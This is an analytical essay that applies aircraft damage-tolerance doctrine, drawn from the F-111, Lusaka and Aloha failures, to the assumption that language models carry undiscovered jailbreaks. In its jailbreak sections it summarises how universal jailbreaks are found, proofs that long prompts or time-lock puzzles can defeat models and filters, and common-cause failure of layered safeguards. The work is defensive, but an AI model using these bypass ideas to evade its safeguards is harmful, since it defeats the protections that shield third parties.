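# Designing AI Deployments on the Assumption That Jailbreaks Already Exist

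## What it means to assume that a flaw is already there

Damage tolerance is an approach to aircraft safety in which engineers assume that a structure already contains flaws, and design and maintain it so that mechanics find and repair each flaw before it causes a failure. The US Air Force developed the approach in the early 1970s after a series of structural failures, according to AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, and civil regulators later built it into the rules for airliners. Engineers assume that a new wing has a crack, rather than trying to prove that it has none. They calculate how fast the crack will grow and schedule inspections so that a mechanic finds it while the wing can still carry its loads.

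People who deploy large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, have a similar problem. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and outsiders then find ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. A jailbreak has usually worked since the model's release without the developer knowing, so it is a latent flaw in the same sense as a crack that a factory inspector missed. Whether the aircraft method can help depends on what an engineer must know to use it, and on whether anyone knows the equivalent about a language model.

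### Safe-life, fail-safe and damage tolerance

Fatigue is the cracking of metal under repeated loads, none of which would break it alone. Every flight pressurises the cabin, flexes the wings and jolts the landing gear. Tiny cracks form and grow a little with each load.

The oldest answer is to retire a part before it cracks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner manufacturers, *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), defines a safe life as the number of flights, landings or hours within which fatigue is unlikely to weaken a structure below its design strength. Engineers load a specimen repeatedly in a laboratory and divide the number of cycles it survives by a scatter factor, which allows for differences between parts and between aircraft histories. The FAA's base value is 3, so a fitting that survived 90,000 simulated landings would leave service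 after 30,000, before any adjustments. The method suits parts such as landing gear, where the FAA accepts that damage-tolerant design may be impracticable. It does not require anyone to find a crack, but the engineer has to know the loads the part will meet and be confident that the part on the aircraft resembles the one tested.

If a fitting leaves the factory with a deep scratch, its calculated life may mean very little, because the laboratory tested a fitting without that scratch. According to AFGROW, the Air Force reviewed its structural failures and concluded that safe-life design did not protect structures that could not tolerate defects from manufacture or service.

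Fail-safe design lets a structure survive the failure of a part. Several members share the load so that the others can carry it if one fails, an arrangement engineers call a multiple load path. The engineer needs to know how the load will redistribute and whether the surviving members are strong enough. Somebody also has to notice the break, because under the FAA's definition the structure keeps its required strength only for "a period of unrepaired use". According to AFGROW, the analyses and tests behind a fail-safe design assume that the redundant member is essentially undamaged. That may be false in an old airframe, where both members have flown the same hours.

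Under damage tolerance the crack is there from the first day, at least on paper. The FAA has manufacturers work from four properties of the damage:

- how well the chosen inspection technique can detect it
- the smallest crack that the technique will pick up
- the strength that the structure retains with the crack in it
- the rate at which the crack is likely to extend

Inspections must take place after a crack becomes detectable and before it reaches critical size, the length at which the structure fails under a load it must be able to carry. (The F-111 case shows the calculation.) If a manufacturer cannot show that maintenance staff would catch a broken member in time, the date of the first inspection comes from a crack-growth calculation that starts with the largest flaw that manufacture or service would probably leave.

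The three approaches overlap in practice. TU Delft's *Safety Philosophies*, a transcript from a university course on aircraft structures, gives a simple rule for choosing between them. Manufacturers certify a component as safe-life if nobody can inspect it, and otherwise damage tolerance applies. The designer then either provides several load paths and inspects them or makes sure that cracks grow slowly enough to leave ample time for repair. *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits* (2011), a service bulletin, explains that the Air Force's 1974 specification allowed both forms of damage tolerance but concentrated on slow crack growth because most combat aircraft contained many structures with only a single load path.

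Two features of this approach matter for the comparison with AI. First, the assumed crack has a specific place, length and rate of growth, and the inspection schedule follows from those numbers. A mechanic who knew only that there may be cracks somewhere would not know when to look. Second, the loads are knowable, and nobody directs them at the aircraft's weakest point. The FAA wants manufacturers to base them on measured statistics of gusts, manoeuvres, landings and cabin pressure.

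### Jailbreaks and the safeguards around a model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. For a more exact definition, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, start from a harmful prompt P_harm that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation T and submits the result:

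P_j = T(P_harm)

The jailbreak succeeds if the model's response to P_j fulfils the intent of the original P_harm. An evasive or garbled answer does not count. The definition does not restrict T, which causes much of the difficulty for defenders.

Some jailbreaks unlock a single answer, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that repeatedly yields accurate harmful information. A harmful project usually takes many questions, so a jailbreak that works only once is of limited use. Prompt injection, in which a system follows instructions hidden in a web page or email that it reads, is a related problem that needs its own defences.

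Developers surround a model with several kinds of safeguard. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, which teaches the model itself to refuse; classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as dangerous; access controls, which limit who can use what; and offline monitoring, which looks for abuse after the fact. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its model GPT-6 Astra, in which the model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky.

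Engineers of critical systems distinguish between safety and security, which AI developers tend to merge. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "safety" for harm that a system does to its surroundings and "security" for harm that the surroundings do to the system. Metal fatigue is a safety problem, while a jailbreak is both, since an outsider first defeats the system and the system's output may then hurt a third party. The aircraft doctrine developed around safety alone, which is a reason to be careful about applying it to jailbreaks.

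### Why nobody can list a model's jailbreaks

Aircraft engineers can list the places where a flaw is likely, but no developer can do the same for a language model. The FAA names door frames, window posts, engine mounts and the skin around cutouts, among others, and tells manufacturers to narrow the list using stress analysis, tests and service experience.

The number of possible inputs is part of the problem. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing for policymakers, puts a typical model's vocabulary at roughly 100,000 pieces of text. A prompt of only twenty pieces can then take 10^100 forms, and real prompts may run to many thousands of pieces. Aircraft also meet endless combinations of gusts and landings, but engineers can test a representative selection and interpolate because a slightly stronger gust generally does slightly more damage. Interpolation is unreliable for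 prompts because a small change of wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

That happens because the model learns the line between refused and accepted requests statistically, from examples. ARI gives an example from image recognition, in which researchers put a few carefully computed stickers on a stop sign and a car's vision system no longer recognised it, although any human driver would have. Developers can collect such failures and train on them, which helps, but no collection covers every manipulation. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher whom ARI quotes, said the field "got nowhere" in a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

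Developers can leave room for error. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block borderline requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so more legitimate users get refusals. Against borderline requests, the margin probably works like the safety factor in an aircraft design. It helps much less against a prompt that the classifier mistakes for something plainly innocent, because that prompt falls well outside the margin.

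Nobody can find a model's flaws by inspecting the model itself. An aircraft inspector can use ultrasound and eddy-current instruments to find cracks below the surface. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and no instrument can identify which ones will produce a jailbreak. Bloomfield and Rushby note that showing a flight-control system meets its specification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, and that such understanding is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The remaining option is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break the safeguards and report what worked. Xu and colleagues observe that this search favours the attacker, who needs only one path that works.

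### Does every model have a jailbreak?

People often confuse the claim that every current model has some jailbreak with the claim that every possible model must have one.

There is strong evidence that jailbreaks already exist. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards the institute had tested. The effort required varied enormously. An expert jailbroke one model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, while another model, tested six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique. Models' capability was almost uncorrelated with their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon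 queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), a press article about tests at Cisco, reports similar results for the major chatbots of summer 2026.

A model that holds up under testing may still have jailbreaks, because the result means only that a particular team, with a particular budget, found nothing that met its criteria. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that two of four leading models held up under its attacks. One of the two was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that its own automated red-teaming had found universal jailbreaks while it was strengthening the safeguards for GPT-5.6. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since OpenAI extended its defences to cover what it found.

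The second claim is a matter for theory, and everything turns on the assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text and a well-behaved one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight of the ill-behaved part, very small. A prompt shifts the weights, because text that is more probable under P₋ is evidence for P₋. If each sentence of a suitable prompt adds, on average, more than a fixed amount β of this evidence, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. If α is one in a million and β is one unit on the natural-logarithm scale, about 14 sentences give the two parts equal weight. Wolf and colleagues proved that for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave about as badly as its ill-behaved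 part. They also observed the predicted drift in experiments on Meta's LLaMA models.

The proof requires that training has left some of the bad behaviour in place, that the two parts remain distinguishable, and that the prompt can be long enough. It covers only the model itself, not a model paired with a separate classifier. It also would not apply if α were exactly zero, which a developer might achieve by, for instance, keeping harmful material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute sees early evidence that such filtering can work, though it is unsure how precise or effective it would be in practice.

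*Mission Impossible* (2024) contains a theorem titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", under which an attacker who can alter a prompt only within set bounds can still, with high probability, jailbreak the model. The theorem assumes that the model produces meaningful text, that its training data included harmful material, and that its responses are not concentrated in an extremely safe region. The argument depends most on the last assumption, because safety training is meant to concentrate responses in a safe region. The paper's case that no developer can do this well enough rests on a judgement, which could be wrong, about how many harmful responses a real training corpus contains.

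*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt before it reaches the model. The proof hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve, which the model has time to do but the filter does not. The result assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see its weights, and that the filter must let innocent prompts through. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but add that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have a record of becoming real ones. Even so, a proof that some models defeat every fast filter does not show that every model has a jailbreak.

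The claim that every model has jailbreaks remains unproved, and without further conditions it is false, because a model that refused every request would have none, though it would also be useless. But developers don't need proof to assume that jailbreaks exist. The Air Force thought it prudent to assume that airframes were damaged because it could not rule damage out, not because it had proved that all of them contained cracks. Tests of current models give developers at least as good a reason to make the same kind of assumption.

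### A table of counterparts

If the assumption carries over to AI, the parts of the doctrine that use it to achieve safety might too. The table pairs each part with its nearest AI counterpart. These pairings are hypotheses for the cases to test, and the last column gives the most obvious way each could fail.

| Aircraft | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the pairing could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Crack | A jailbreak that the developer has not yet found | A crack has a length and a growth rate; a jailbreak has no agreed equivalent of either |
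| Load | The prompts that users and attackers send | Attackers choose their prompts after studying the defences |
| Inspection | Red-teaming and monitoring of use | A search that finds nothing puts no clear limit on what remains |
| Repair | Retraining the model or updating a classifier | A variant of the same jailbreak may still work |
| Second load path | A further safeguard behind the first | One technique may defeat both |

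The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download cannot patch copies that other people are running.

A calculation by ARI illustrates the last row. Five safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through only 0.001%, provided that they fail independently. If the same attacks defeat all five, the figure is 10%, no better than a single safeguard. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Assuming that safeguards fail independently is much like the fail-safe designer's assumption that the second member is sound.

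Three questions apply to every case from here on. What did the people responsible assume about flaws? What kept a flaw from causing harm? And would that protection still work against someone searching for the flaw?

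## The F-111 wing failure of 1969 and the inspection interval

On 22 December 1969 a US Air Force F-111, a fighter-bomber whose wings sweep back for high-speed flight, lost its left wing as it pulled up from a practice attack at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Both crew members died. The aircraft was almost new, with 105 flying hours according to Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010) in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety, Including a Compendium of Selected Structural Accidents*, or 107 according to Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016) in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*. Tiffany and colleagues put the load at 4.0 g, or four times the aircraft's weight, and Wanhill and colleagues put it at about 3.5 g, both well below the design limit of 7.33 g.

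The wing broke at its pivot fitting, the steel part on which it swings. The fitting's lower plate had contained a 23.4 mm by 5.9 mm flaw since manufacture. Tiffany and colleagues describe it as a forging lap, a fold of metal pressed into the surface during forging. Lincoln (2000), in *Effect of Aircraft Failures on USAF Structural Requirements*, reports that the metallurgists blamed a crack that opened as the part cooled after its last forging. Flying had added only a narrow band of fatigue cracking around the flaw's edge. No other part could hold the wing once the plate broke.

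Factory inspectors had repeatedly missed the flaw, according to a review quoted in *Historical Rationale for Design Restrictions on D6AC Steel in U.S. Aerospace Structures* (Flores-Lamb and Motes, 2019). Lincoln explains why all three of their inspection methods failed. Magnetic inspection relies on iron particles gathering at a crack in magnetised steel, but this part was so large and awkwardly shaped that the field was too weak to move them. Ultrasound could not detect a flaw at that angle to the surface. X-rays probably failed because the crack was tightly closed and also badly angled. The flaw's orientation was therefore a common cause of failure for ultrasound and X-rays.

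The design had also passed its fatigue test. After engineers corrected several earlier failures, a test wing box survived 16,000 simulated flight hours. Dividing that by a scatter factor of four gives a safe life of 4,000 hours, but the Air Force credited the F-111 with 6,000 because the test loads were harsher than those it expected in service. Tiffany and colleagues add that testing eventually reached 40,000 hours, nearly 400 times as long as the lost aircraft had flown. The result did not apply to that aircraft because the test specimens lacked its flaw.

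The Air Force immediately grounded every F-111. Lincoln concedes that it would have had some justification for treating the flaw as a one-off, because nobody managed to reproduce the failure in a laboratory and no other F-111 failed the same way. But flaws had caused failures in other aircraft too. A Northrop F-5, a light fighter, lost a wing after 1,900 hours because of a tool mark, although the type had passed a 16,000-hour test. Tiffany and colleagues also cite an Air Force study of 12 fleets in the late 1960s, in which more than 56% of fatigue cracks had started at material or manufacturing defects.

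### Putting a flaw in every critical place

A scientific advisory board that investigated the accident recommended damage-tolerant design for all future weapons systems, according to AFGROW's *Historical Perspective on Structural Integrity in the USAF*. The Air Force wrote the recommendation into two documents. MIL-STD-1530 (September 1972) set out the overall programme and required a plan for the inspection, modification and other maintenance of each type of aircraft. MIL-A-83444 (July 1974) contained the detailed damage tolerance requirements. The Department of Defense (2016) later issued revision D of MIL-STD-1530.

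Under these rules, the designer of a new structure assumes a flaw in each element whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft. AFGROW's *Summary of Damage Tolerance Design Guidelines* specifies that the flaw be in the most highly stressed region and in the worst orientation. For structures that depend on slow crack growth, the standard flaw is a 1.27 mm (0.05 inch) corner crack at a fastener hole, or a surface crack 3.18 mm deep away from holes.

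Real defects are more varied than that. Drills leave burrs and scratches, welds shrink and crack, and castings trap foreign material. The Air Force concluded that nobody could model them all, so it used a sharp crack of fixed size to represent every kind. AFGROW's *Intact Structure Primary Damage Assumption* explains that designers set this size at about the largest flaw the production line's inspection methods could miss, which is larger than a typical defect.

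The flaw in the F-111's pivot fitting was 5.9 mm deep, almost twice the 3.18 mm that MIL-A-83444 later prescribed, so an engineer who started from the prescribed size would have calculated too long a life. The standard size is a judgement about how large a flaw can leave the factory undetected, and it can be wrong. Tiffany and colleagues warn against applying the standard sizes mechanically, and note that some titanium castings on the later F-22 fighter also called for a much larger assumption.

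The judgement has held up well overall. Tiffany and colleagues write that the Air Force lost far fewer aircraft to structural failure after the 1974 requirements, and they defend the flaw sizes by citing three and a half decades of use. Tiffany had sat on the F-111 advisory board, so he was partly judging his own work, but Lincoln, another Air Force engineer, reached a similar verdict. Losses did continue, however. The Air Force attributed 37 to structural failure between 1972 and the 2010 review, and fatigue accounted for 44% of them.

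### How fast a crack grows

Once the designer has assumed a crack, they analyze its growth using fracture mechanics, the study of how cracked materials break. The central quantity is the stress intensity factor, K, which measures how strongly a crack concentrates stress at its tip. A longer crack or a higher stress makes K larger. The part breaks when K reaches the fracture toughness, a value that depends on the material and its temperature.

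Below that value the crack grows a little with each cycle of loading. The standard description of this growth is the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the crack size, N is the number of load cycles, and da/dN is the growth per cycle. Engineers measure C and m in laboratory tests of the material. ΔK is the range of stress intensity over one cycle:

ΔK = YΔσ√(πa)

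Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle, and Y is a correction for the shape of the part and the crack. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a growth rate that depends on the crack's current size:

da/dN = C(YΔσ√π)^m · a^(m/2)

To find how many cycles the crack needs to grow from an initial size a₀ to the critical size a_c, the engineer rearranges the equation and integrates. For any m other than 2 the result is:

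N = [a₀^(1−m/2) − a_c^(1−m/2)] / [(m/2 − 1) · C · (YΔσ√π)^m]

With m = 3 this simplifies to:

N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a_c) / [C(YΔσ)³π^(3/2)]

This example is illustrative and does not describe the F-111 or any other real part. It uses m = 3, C = 10⁻¹⁰ (for crack sizes in metres and stress intensities in MPa√m), Y = 1 and a stress range of 100 MPa. The crack begins at 1.27 mm and becomes critical at 25 mm. In metres, 1/√a₀ is 28.06 and 1/√a_c is 6.32, a difference of 21.74. The denominator is 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁶ × 5.57, or 5.57 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing twice the difference by the denominator gives about 78,000 cycles for the crack to reach critical size.

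Most of those cycles pass while the crack is small. At 1.27 mm it grows by about 25 millionths of a millimetre per cycle, and at 25 mm it grows almost ninety times as fast. The life therefore depends heavily on the assumed starting size, which is why the Air Force took such care over it. Starting at 3.18 mm instead would shorten the life to about 41,000 cycles, whereas a tougher material that doubled the critical crack size would add less than 9%.

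Crack growth is less regular in real parts because an aircraft meets loads of many sizes, and their sequence matters. An occasional heavy load can slow a crack's later growth. Lincoln describes two fatigue tests of the KC-135 tanker. In 1962, engineers applied 90% of the design limit load every 200 flights and found 367 cracks. In 1972, they applied only 62% and found 1,060. Wanhill and colleagues say that very short cracks, well below half a millimetre, are hard to model at all. The flaws the Air Force assumes are larger than that.

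### From crack life to inspection interval

In *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Operational Life Limits*, the Air Force sets the inspection interval at half the time a crack needs to grow to critical size. For a crack that needs 78,000 cycles to become critical, the first inspection is therefore due by 39,000 cycles.

Later inspections use a different starting size. *MIL-STD-1798C*, a related military standard, bases repeat intervals on the smallest flaw that inspectors can detect. An inspection that finds nothing shows only that any remaining crack is probably too small for the technique to find, and that size may be larger than the flaw assumed when the part was new. In a worked example of a wing skin in AFGROW's *In-Service Flaw Assumptions Following Inspection*, the engineer assumes that a crack 6.35 mm long remains after a clean result.

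Suppose that inspection of the illustrative part reliably finds only cracks above 5 mm. Growth from 5 mm to 25 mm takes about 28,000 cycles, so the repeat interval is half that, or 14,000 cycles.

Halving the repeat interval gives inspectors two good opportunities to find the assumed crack before it becomes critical at 78,000 cycles. At the first inspection, after 39,000 cycles, the crack measures 3.4 mm and inspectors will probably miss it. It measures 5.6 mm at 53,000 cycles and 11.3 mm at 67,000. With a repeat interval of the full 28,000 cycles, a crack slightly under 5 mm at one inspection would be close to breaking the part by the next, which would be the last chance to find it.

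Halving also leaves room for errors in the calculation, though less than one might expect. If crews fly the aircraft harder and the stress range rises by 20%, the crack grows about 1.73 times as fast (1.2³, because m is 3). If the heaviest load also rises by 20%, the part will break at a crack length of about 17.4 mm instead of 25 mm, because critical size varies with the inverse square of stress.

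| Illustrative case | Cycles from 1.27 mm to critical | First inspection due | Cycles from 5 mm to critical | Repeat interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MPa, critical at 25 mm | 78,100 | 39,000 | 28,100 | 14,000 |
| 120 MPa, critical at 25 mm | 45,200 | 22,600 | 16,200 | 8,100 |
| 120 MPa, critical at 17.4 mm | 42,600 | 21,300 | 13,600 | 6,800 |

If nobody tells the maintenance engineers about the harder flying, inspectors will keep checking every 14,000 cycles. But the one-fifth increase in stress has used up the entire factor of two. A 5 mm crack now becomes critical in only 13,600 cycles, so it can break the part between two inspections that both take place on time.

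Lincoln reports that the Air Force's training command changed how it flew the T-38, a jet trainer, without telling the engineers who set the inspection schedule. The inspection intervals stayed the same, and an aircraft failed in service.

For parts that nobody can inspect, the Air Force accepts a design if the assumed crack would take at least two full service lives to become critical. According to Wanhill and colleagues, civil authorities reject that approach and keep such parts in the safe-life category.

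### What an inspection can find

"Reliably finds" is defined in terms of the probability of detection, which is the proportion of cracks of a given size that inspectors would find with a given technique under given conditions. This probability rises with crack size, but no technique is certain to find a crack at the sizes that matter. Lincoln gives the Air Force's criterion as a probability of 0.9 with 95% confidence. In the example, the 5 mm threshold would be the size at which the Air Force could be 95% confident that inspectors find at least nine cracks in ten.

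Engineers measure the detection rate by giving inspectors specimens with cracks of known size and counting how many they find. If the true rate were only 90%, an inspector would have about a 5% chance of finding all 29 cracks in a set of 29, so a perfect score on 29 specimens is just enough to meet the confidence requirement. Any miss means testing more specimens. The cracks in the specimens must also resemble those in the fleet, which is possible because engineers know what fatigue cracks look like and can grow them in a laboratory.

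A second inspection may also fail for the same reason as the first, because a crack whose angle makes it hard to detect will still be at that angle. The F-111's factory inspectors missed such a crack with two different instruments.

The Air Force's bulletin also warns that inspectors may become complacent after repeatedly searching for rare flaws and finding none. Lincoln considers a missed crack considerably more likely than an initial flaw larger than the assumed one, which suggests that inspection is the weakest part of the method.

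When the Air Force adopted damage tolerance, its engineers expected inspections to protect even single-load-path structures from stray flaws indefinitely. They assumed, among other things, that inspectors would carry out every required search and reliably find each crack in time, and that repair depots could keep up with the work. Tiffany and colleagues now consider these assumptions false, especially for ageing aircraft with widespread fatigue damage, meaning cracks in many places at once.

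### Proof testing in the cold

The usual inspection schedule was close to useless for the F-111. The flaw had grown from its size at delivery to fracture in about 105 hours, so an interval of half that time would have been little more than 50 hours, and the available instruments could not reliably detect the flaw anyway. The Air Force needed a way to rule out dangerous cracks without relying on anyone to see them.

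It used a proof test, in which engineers put a heavy load on a structure once, under controlled conditions, to see whether it breaks. According to AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations*, Tiffany and a colleague, Masters, first suggested in 1965 that such a test could be used to look for cracks, and engineers first applied the idea to rocket motor cases and tanks after a series of failed launches. Tiffany brought the idea to the F-111 investigation.

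The reasoning runs backwards from fracture mechanics. A part breaks when the stress intensity at a crack reaches the fracture toughness. If the part survives a known proof stress, it cannot contain a crack larger than:

a_max = (1/π) · (K_c / (Yσ_proof))²

K_c is the fracture toughness during the test. Cold makes the F-111's steel more brittle, which lowers K_c and therefore a_max. A crack that would be harmless at normal temperatures breaks the part in the test, so any cracks in an aircraft that survives can still grow somewhat before they become dangerous in ordinary service.

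Suppose that cooling halved the illustrative part's toughness and that the proof stress equalled the highest stress the part must withstand in service. If the part passed the test, any remaining crack would be no larger than a quarter of 25 mm, or 6.25 mm. At normal temperature that crack would need about 22,700 further cycles to become critical, so the engineer could schedule the next test within that number of cycles.

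The Air Force chilled each F-111 to −40 °C and loaded it to its design limits, +7.33 g and −2.4 g. By February 1972 it had tested 340 aircraft. It repeated the test after about 1,500 flight hours and later extended the interval to 3,000, according to Tiffany and colleagues, although AFGROW gives 1,000. The programme was expensive because the Air Force had to pay for test facilities in Texas and California and take every aircraft out of service for testing.

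By 2000, Lincoln reports, 11 major failures had occurred during these tests. Each began at a defect that could have destroyed the aircraft in flight, and each aircraft would have failed before reaching its fatigue-tested life. The Air Force responded as though it had lost the aircraft in flight, inspecting the rest of the fleet and modifying it where necessary. These failures are probably the best evidence that the Air Force was right not to dismiss the 1969 flaw as a freak, because they showed that the fleet contained other dangerous defects, even though that exact one never recurred.

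A proof test gives a bound because loads can be ranked by severity. A wing that survives 7.33 g in the cold will also survive 4 g in the warm, at least until its cracks grow, so the engineer still needs the Paris law to decide when to repeat the test. The bound also covers only the parts that the test stresses heavily. Prompts can't be ranked by severity, so red-teaming gives no such bound.

### What the calculation needs

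The inspection interval rests on four conditions, and each of them has failed on some aircraft.

Engineers have to know the critical locations. On 2 November 2007 an F-15C fighter broke apart in midair during a training exercise because of a fatigue crack in a longeron, a beam running along the fuselage. The crack was at a highly stressed spot that neither the original analysis nor the fatigue test had revealed. The manufacturer had also made the part thinner than the drawings required. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that if engineers had identified the spot early and set inspection intervals for it, inspectors would have examined it at least twice before the accident.

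They also need a measured load history and a reason to expect future loads to resemble it. The loads in the F-15C's original fatigue test were milder than those in service by a factor of ten or more. The T-38 shows the other problem, where the original measurements may be sound but the aircraft is later flown differently.

Scheduled inspections work only if damage grows gradually, at a rate engineers can predict. When a fragment of a broken engine cuts through a fuselage, the damage is full size immediately, so an inspection can't catch it early. Protection against that kind of damage has to come from fail-safe design.

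Finally, inspectors must be able to detect the damage before it becomes critical. They could not do this on the KC-135 tanker. Boeing and the Air Force had chosen a brittle aluminium alloy for the lower wing skin to save weight, and its critical crack size was nearly the same as the smallest size inspectors could detect. In one case the crack was still hidden beneath a fastener head when the panel broke. Tiffany and colleagues count 28 incidents of sudden cracking between 1966 and 1977. None of them destroyed an aircraft, because the neighbouring structure held. The Air Force eventually replaced the skins with a tougher alloy.

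When any of these conditions fails, nobody can calculate a trustworthy inspection interval, although redundancy may still protect the system, as on the KC-135, or a proof test may, as on the F-111. For the AI cases the conditions become four tests:

1. Can the people responsible name the places where a flaw would lead to serious harm, completely enough to direct a search?
2. Do they have a record of the inputs that the system meets, and good reason to think that future inputs will resemble it?
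3. Does a flaw become dangerous gradually, at a rate that someone can measure?
4. Can a search find the flaw, with a known probability, before it can cause serious harm?

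## Lusaka 1977 and Aloha 1988: when redundancy and inspection failed

Redundancy can fail as well. On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft flown by the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, in Zambia, when the right half of its tailplane broke off. The tailplane is the small wing at the back of an aircraft that pushes the tail down and so holds the nose up. Without it, the 707 dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. Boeing had given the tailplane a spare member to carry the load if the main one broke. According to the official British report, *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), the main member had broken earlier, probably up to 100 flights before the crash, and nobody had noticed.

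### Why the spare member broke too

The rear spar, a beam running outwards from the fuselage, carried about 95% of the load on the 707's tailplane, according to *Boeing 707-300*, a later FAA review of the accident. On the first 707s, this spar had two chords, the strips along its top and bottom edges that resist bending. Boeing tested that design under full load by breaking the pin that attached the top chord, and the rest of the structure held.

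The 707-300 had a larger tailplane, so Boeing added a third chord halfway down the spar as a reserve. Boeing placed it where bending neither stretches nor compresses the spar and fitted its pin loosely, so it carried no load in normal flight and would not fatigue along with the top chord.

Boeing never tested the new arrangement. Its engineers calculated that if the top chord broke, the load would pass through the middle chord to the fuselage. They focused on a break at the lug, the fitting at the chord's inner end. The actual break came about 36 cm further out, which left a short, very stiff stub of top chord. Load passed down into the middle chord as predicted, but much of it then went back up into the stub, which carried about 30% of the total bending load. This pulled the middle chord's upper flange across the grain, the direction in which the metal was weaker. The flange began to peel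 away, the crack turned down through the chord, and the remaining structure failed.

Wilkinson's team repeated the strength calculation with the original assumptions and again found that the damaged spar should have survived, so more careful arithmetic would not have exposed the error. Boeing exposed it by cutting the top chord of another tailplane and loading the tailplane until the spar broke, at about 35% above the bending load of a steady approach to Lusaka. A pilot who pulled the elevator fully up during the approach could have exceeded that breaking load by as much as 25%.

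The original crack also came from a change meant to improve the design. Flight tests had shown that the larger tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its upper aluminium skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin fed more load through its fasteners into the top chord, and a crack started at the eleventh fastener hole. In Boeing's fatigue test of the older tailplane, cracks had appeared only after 240,000 simulated flights, whereas the Dan-Air aircraft had made 16,723 landings.

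### Why inspectors did not find the crack

The crack grew for about 7,200 flights before the top chord failed. Boeing recommended an external visual check of the area every 1,800 flying hours, but the schedule allowed only 24 minutes per side for the spar and several other items. Wilkinson found that partial cracks in the chord were practically invisible, even with a dye that highlights them. A more thorough internal inspection covered only a quarter of the fleet every 21,000 hours (14,000 at Dan-Air), and inspectors had poor access to the front of the spar.

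The visual check made sense if the fail-safe design worked. The top chord would break completely, the gap would open, and an inspector would see it at the next check while the middle chord carried the load. But the damaged tailplane did not last long enough. The aircraft had recently averaged about 3.8 hours per flight, so the 1,800 hours between checks came to nearly 480 flights. If the structure could survive 100 flights with a broken chord, a check would have fallen within that period only about one time in five. The last check was 176 flights before the crash, when the chord was probably still intact.

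There had been other signs. Someone had replaced several fasteners near the crack with weaker ones, probably because the originals had loosened or bent. Similar fastener damage was widespread on 707-300s, but mechanics considered loose fasteners routine, and nobody connected them with an overloaded spar. After the accident, inspectors found cracks in the tailplane spars of 38 of the 521 aircraft with this design.

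Wilkinson concluded that a structure with one spare member is "only failsafe whilst the primary structure is intact". Redundancy protects only if people notice when it is gone, and a good spare member can make the loss harder to notice because the aircraft keeps flying normally. The Lusaka cockpit recording contains no hint that the crew felt anything wrong before the tailplane came off. Layered AI safeguards have the same problem. If a second filter catches everything the first one misses, the developer sees no harm and may not realise that the first has stopped working unless someone monitors each filter separately.

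### What the FAA required after 1977

Four days after the crash, the FAA ordered a visual inspection of the spars. Nine days later it ordered an inspection with eddy-current instruments or dye, and in July it required a better eddy-current method. It then had airlines repeat the inspection every 375 flights, and in 1979 it made them add a fourth chord.

The general rule on fatigue in airliner structures, the FAA's FAR 25.571, also changed. Under the old version, a manufacturer could comply by showing "by analysis and/or tests" that catastrophe was not probable after a single principal member failed. The accompanying guidance recommended an inspection programme but did not require one. Amendment 45, issued on 1 December 1978, required manufacturers of new types to carry out a damage tolerance evaluation and use the results to set inspections, or other procedures, that would prevent catastrophic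 fatigue failure. The FAA had given notice of a review in November 1976, before the Lusaka accident, but many in the industry consider the accident the final push for the reform.

Older aircraft types received a supplementary inspection programme based on the same ideas, which was due to take effect for the Boeing 737 by November 1985. Engineers reviewed the structure to decide which parts needed new, targeted inspections. They left out the thin fuselage skin because they expected any serious crack there to be obvious.

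### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines 737 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet between Hilo and Honolulu when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant who was standing in the aisle out of the aircraft. Eight other people suffered serious injuries, and the pilots landed on Maui. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights. A passenger later said that she had seen a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but had not told the crew.

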